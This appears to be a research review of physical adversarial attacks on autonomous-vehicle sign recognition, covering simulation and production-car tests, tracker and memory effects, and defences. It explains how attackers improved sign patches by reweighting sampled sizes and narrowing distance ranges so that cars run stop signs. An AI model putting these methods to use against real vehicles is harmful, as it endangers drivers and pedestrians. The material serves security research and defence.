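In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, examined whether altered signs that fool a detector also make a vehicle drive past the stop line. They tested three attacks: RP2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a newer one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

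They printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m. They divided the approach into nine ranges, mostly 5 m long, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames per measurement. Then, in a driving simulator, whenever the car should have detected the stop sign, a program randomly kept or deleted the detection according to the rate measured for that distance.

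The simulated car used a tracker instead of voting across frames. A tracker is a program that follows an object from frame to frame and predicts where it should appear next. It starts to follow an object after the detector has found it in several successive frames (four in settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software), and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several successive frames (six in the Apollo settings). The tracker therefore keeps following a sign through a short run of misses.

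None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the detectors had missed the altered signs in up to 71.2 percent of frames. Each attack had ten runs with every combination of detector and speed at which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 m at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker did not drop it.

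The 71.2 percent figure makes the contrast with zero look larger than it is. It is RP2's average on YOLOv2 over all nine ranges, but YOLOv2 never found even the clean sign beyond 20 m. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the clean sign is 66 percent. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. In this test, then, the attack had little effect at the distances where the car needed to see the sign, and this was as much a reason the car stopped as its tracker was.

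Deleting detections at random also means the simulation again treats misses as independent from frame to frame. If a detector misses half the frames in some range, random deletion rarely produces six misses in a row, whereas a real attack might cause all its misses in consecutive frames. The simulation could therefore understate the effect of such an attack. This probably changed few of the results, because near the braking distance the detectors usually found the altered signs in nearly every frame, and the order of so few misses hardly matters.

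### Sampling the sizes that a camera records

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the way attackers had used EOT. In each round, the attacker's program draws a size for the sign in the image, and earlier attacks drew every size in a range equally often. A camera on a moving car does not record every size equally often. To see why, let the car start at distance *D₀* and drive at speed *v* while the camera takes *η* frames a second. After *F* frames the remaining distance is *D₀* − *vF*/*η*. By the pinhole relation, a sign of real width *W* then has a width in pixels of *s* = *fW*/*Z*, where *Z* is that remaining distance. Solving for *F* gives the number of frames taken before the sign reaches width *s*:

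$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fW}{s}\right)$$

The derivative is the number of frames that the camera takes for each extra pixel of width:

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f W}{v s^2}$$

When a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. With the camera assumed in the earlier table of distances, a 30-inch sign grows from 19 pixels at 40 m to 152 pixels at 5 m. If a program draws sizes evenly from that range, signs more than 20 m away make up 14 percent of its draws, but 57 percent of the frames in the drive. Signs between 10 m and 5 m away make up 57 percent of the draws and 14 percent of the frames. The earlier attackers had trained mostly on large, close signs.

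The second change was to narrow the range of distances. Once the car is closer than its minimum braking distance, it can't stop in time whatever the detector reports. Beyond the distance at which the detector can find a clean sign, the attack is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore searched only the distances in between. In a purely simulated comparison using RP2, a pattern optimized for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81.1 percent of frames at 15 to 20 m. A pattern optimized for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in only 1 percent of frames at that distance, although it worked almost perfectly at 4 to 5 m. Optimizing one pattern for every distance can therefore make it fail at the distances where detection determines whether the car stops.

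The table gives the share of runs in which the simulated car drove past the stop line:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size distribution only | New range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
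| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

(The 10 percent required one more change, the penalty on total variation that the RP2 team had used to make its patterns smoother.)

Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to decide farther away, where the patterns are stronger. The detection rates behind the last row of the table show how completely the outcome depends on distance. They are the shares of frames in which YOLOv5 found each sign:

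| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | Attack with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph the car needs about 20 m to stop. Farther away than that, the improved pattern hid the sign in at least 93 percent of frames in every distance range. YOLOv5 detected the sign in nearly every frame within 15 m, but by then it was too late to stop, and the car ran the sign every time. The few detections between 20 and 30 m could have been enough to stop a car that stores a sign after one detection, but they were too rare for a tracker that needs several in a row.

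Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test with three sets of tracker settings and two braking rates. The improved attack succeeded in 98 percent of runs on average. The original attack never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it made the car run the sign in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 percent with settings from Autoware, another driving system. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the vehicle therefore depends partly on hard braking. At the lower rate, a car needs 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames at distances of 35 to 40 m. The comparison includes no clean sign at that braking rate, so the attack may not have caused some of those failures.

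### Altered signs in front of production cars

In simulation, researchers choose the software the car runs. Production cars are a harder target because an attacker has to compute the pattern against a different detector and hope it transfers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving.

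Jia and colleagues tried the same with a 2021 car model whose system recognized only speed limits. They computed their patterns against YOLOv5 and imitated a car's camera by adding blur and resolution changes to EOT's usual transformations. In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h, starting 30 m from the sign, they hid a 40 km/h limit from YOLOv5 in 96.48 percent of 824 frames, so a majority vote over a whole approach would not have recovered it. They also drove the production car past two versions of the altered sign. This car normally shows a limit on its screen just after passing the sign, but it did not show 40 for either version.

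Jia and colleagues tested only one car and tried each attack on it once, according to a later paper from the Irvine group, whose members had asked them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. Two could recognize stop signs and three could recognize 25 mph limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. For each kind of sign, they computed six patterns by using three attacks (RP2, Zhao and colleagues' and Jia and colleagues') against two detectors (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN). They drove each car toward each sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 m away, and watched whether the car displayed the sign.

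The car displayed the altered sign in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations, and in none of the runs for the other two. Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One used an RP2 pattern made for Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' attack made for YOLOv5. Jia and colleagues' attack failed on all four cars, although the Irvine group's copy of it had worked as well as the original against YOLOv5. UC Irvine (2025) stressed in its announcement of the study that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some vehicles, but this was true of only one function in one of the four cars.

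While looking for the reason, the researchers found that most of the cars kept signs in memory. They parked a car, held up a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, in every run, even after a minute. A tracker usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's type and position until they had driven past it. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

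### A formula for sign memory

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula for the chance that hiding succeeds:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{n v t}}$$

Here *d* is the distance over which the detector can find a clean sign, divided into *n* ranges, and *fᵢ* is the share of frames in range *i* in which the attack hides the sign. The car travels at speed *v* and must see the sign for a time *t* to store it, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances, and the formula multiplies the attacker's success rates across them. The experiments showed that one second was long enough to store a sign, so the researchers averaged over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

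The formula's results are much lower than the frame averages. With full access to the detector, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames between 0 and 30 m, but its calculated chance of success against a car with memory is 6.6 percent. Jia and colleagues' attack falls from 47.5 to 5.2 percent, and Zhao and colleagues' from 87.1 to 45.1 percent. Weakness at a single range of distances is enough to make an attack fail, and RP2 worked in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 m.

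This is the most convincing account so far of how successive frames protect a vehicle, but it counts any detection before the car reaches the sign as a success for the car. That is reasonable for a speed limit, which the tested cars displayed only after passing the sign, but too lenient for a stop sign. In the 2023 simulation, the improved attack on YOLOv5 had a success rate of zero between 5 and 10 m, so the formula would put its overall chance of success at zero. Yet the simulated car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, because by that range it was too close to stop. For a vehicle that has to stop, the product should include only the ranges at which it can still brake in time.

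Multiplying the rates also assumes that the outcomes in different ranges are independent. Suppose that an attack hides a sign for the entire approach in nine drives out of ten, and fails throughout the tenth because of glare. Its rate is 90 percent in every range. With five chances to store the sign, the formula gives 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, but the attack actually succeeds in 90 percent of drives. The tests on production cars also suggest that outcomes are not independent, since all 30 combinations either failed three times or succeeded three times. Each outcome seems to have depended on the pairing of sign and car, and little on chance.

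The researchers ran those tests at 5 mph for safety, which probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. If the detection distance is 30 m, the storage time is half a second and the attack works in 90 percent of frames, then by the formula a car at 30 mph has 4.5 chances to store the sign, and the attack succeeds 62 percent of the time. At 5 mph the car has about 27 chances, and the success rate falls to 6 percent. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at road speed.

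Memory also doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car they fooled had memory for stop signs, and the only car without memory recognized all six altered stop signs. For that car, at least, the most likely explanation is that patterns computed against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN did not transfer to its detector. When the Irvine group tried the attacks on six other research detectors, the share of frames in which the attacks hid the sign fell to about 39 percent, even before accounting for memory.

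Memory helps an attacker who creates fake signs. If a poster fools the detector into reporting a sign during only half of the approach, a car with memory still stores the false sign. Wang and colleagues prove that creating a sign is never harder than hiding one when the success rates are equal in every range. Their formulas give success rates of 87.6 percent for creating a stop sign and 45.1 percent for hiding one, using Zhao and colleagues' attacks with full access to the detector.

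### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* confirms the prediction about fake signs. In 97 percent of passes, its images, made with a text-to-image model, caused two production cars to display a sign that was not there. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that one success could not count twice. In simulation, a car approaching a fake stop sign stopped in all ten runs with their image and in none with images from three earlier attacks. They attribute the difference mainly to range, which also determines whether attacks that hide signs succeed. In a separate outdoor comparison, YOLOv3 recognized their image as a stop sign from 30 m, but an earlier pattern only from about 15 m, too late to affect the car's decision.

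However, a detector's errors do not always change what the vehicle does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patterns meant to make the detector report a stop sign. In several tests, the vehicle did not stop even though the detector reported a stop sign in a high share of frames. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

The newest results on hidden stop signs come from August 2026. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, printed a patch using the Irvine group's improved method, attached it to a real stop sign and drove a camera toward it from 20 m. This is how often an undefended YOLO detector failed to detect the sign correctly:

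| Distance | Frames in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | 0% |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

Wu and colleagues explain that the camera could not capture enough of the pattern beyond 12 m, and that the attacker had rarely trained the program on views from the last few metres. This order is the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues and the Irvine group had measured, and it is what Lu and colleagues had relied on in 2017. The method is the same as in the 2023 study, so a patch's working range evidently also depends on the camera, the detector and the print. A car that stored a detection of the sign from 12 m or farther would have stopped from any speed up to about 45 km/h.

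In a third-party vehicle security challenge, a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller, and Wu and colleagues optimized two new patches for that camera. At 20 km/h and 10 frames a second, the patches worked in 75.9 and 71.9 percent of frames. Those averages are close to the 72.5 percent in the nine-frame example. None of these figures is enough to determine whether the car would have stopped.

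Wu and colleagues tested a simulated car whose stopping rule falls somewhere between voting and memory. The car begins to stop once the detector has found the sign in three frames within a short window, at least two of them consecutive. Requiring three frames is meant to filter out brief false detections. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, it missed more stops at higher speeds. At 40 km/h, matching the patch's brightness to that of its surroundings weakened the attack. The car still missed more than half of its stops when the researchers adjusted the brightness 60 percent of the way, and over 10 percent when they matched it completely.

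They also varied how often the car ran its detector, which is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether extra frames help. For the undefended car, the rate of missed stops depended mainly on speed and hardly on the number of frames per second. If misses were independent, a higher frame rate would have reduced missed stops, because each extra frame would have been another chance to detect the sign. Extra frames add little if the detector tends to miss the sign in many consecutive frames.

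In Wu and colleagues' defence, the car tracks signs across successive frames. If a tracked sign disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the car switches on a set of randomly varied detectors, which are hard to fool with one pattern. On the outdoor test drive, this cut the attack's average success rate to 5.8 percent, and running the varied detectors all the time cut it to 2.5 percent. In the simulation, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the version that waits for a disappearance occasionally missed one because the car had too few frames to start tracking the sign.

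Such a defence works only if the tracker detects the sign before the attack hides it. *RACF* (2026) builds a similar condition into its tests of a car that brakes based on accumulated detections and an estimate of the sign's distance. The simulated patch appears only after the detector has found the sign steadily, and it lasts between 0.5 and 3 seconds. Of the two production cars in the Irvine study that recognized stop signs, only one could have kept the sign in memory through such a gap. In the 2023 simulation, the Irvine group's attack hid the sign almost completely from the limit of the detector's range down to the braking distance, which would leave a tracker or a memory very few detections to use.
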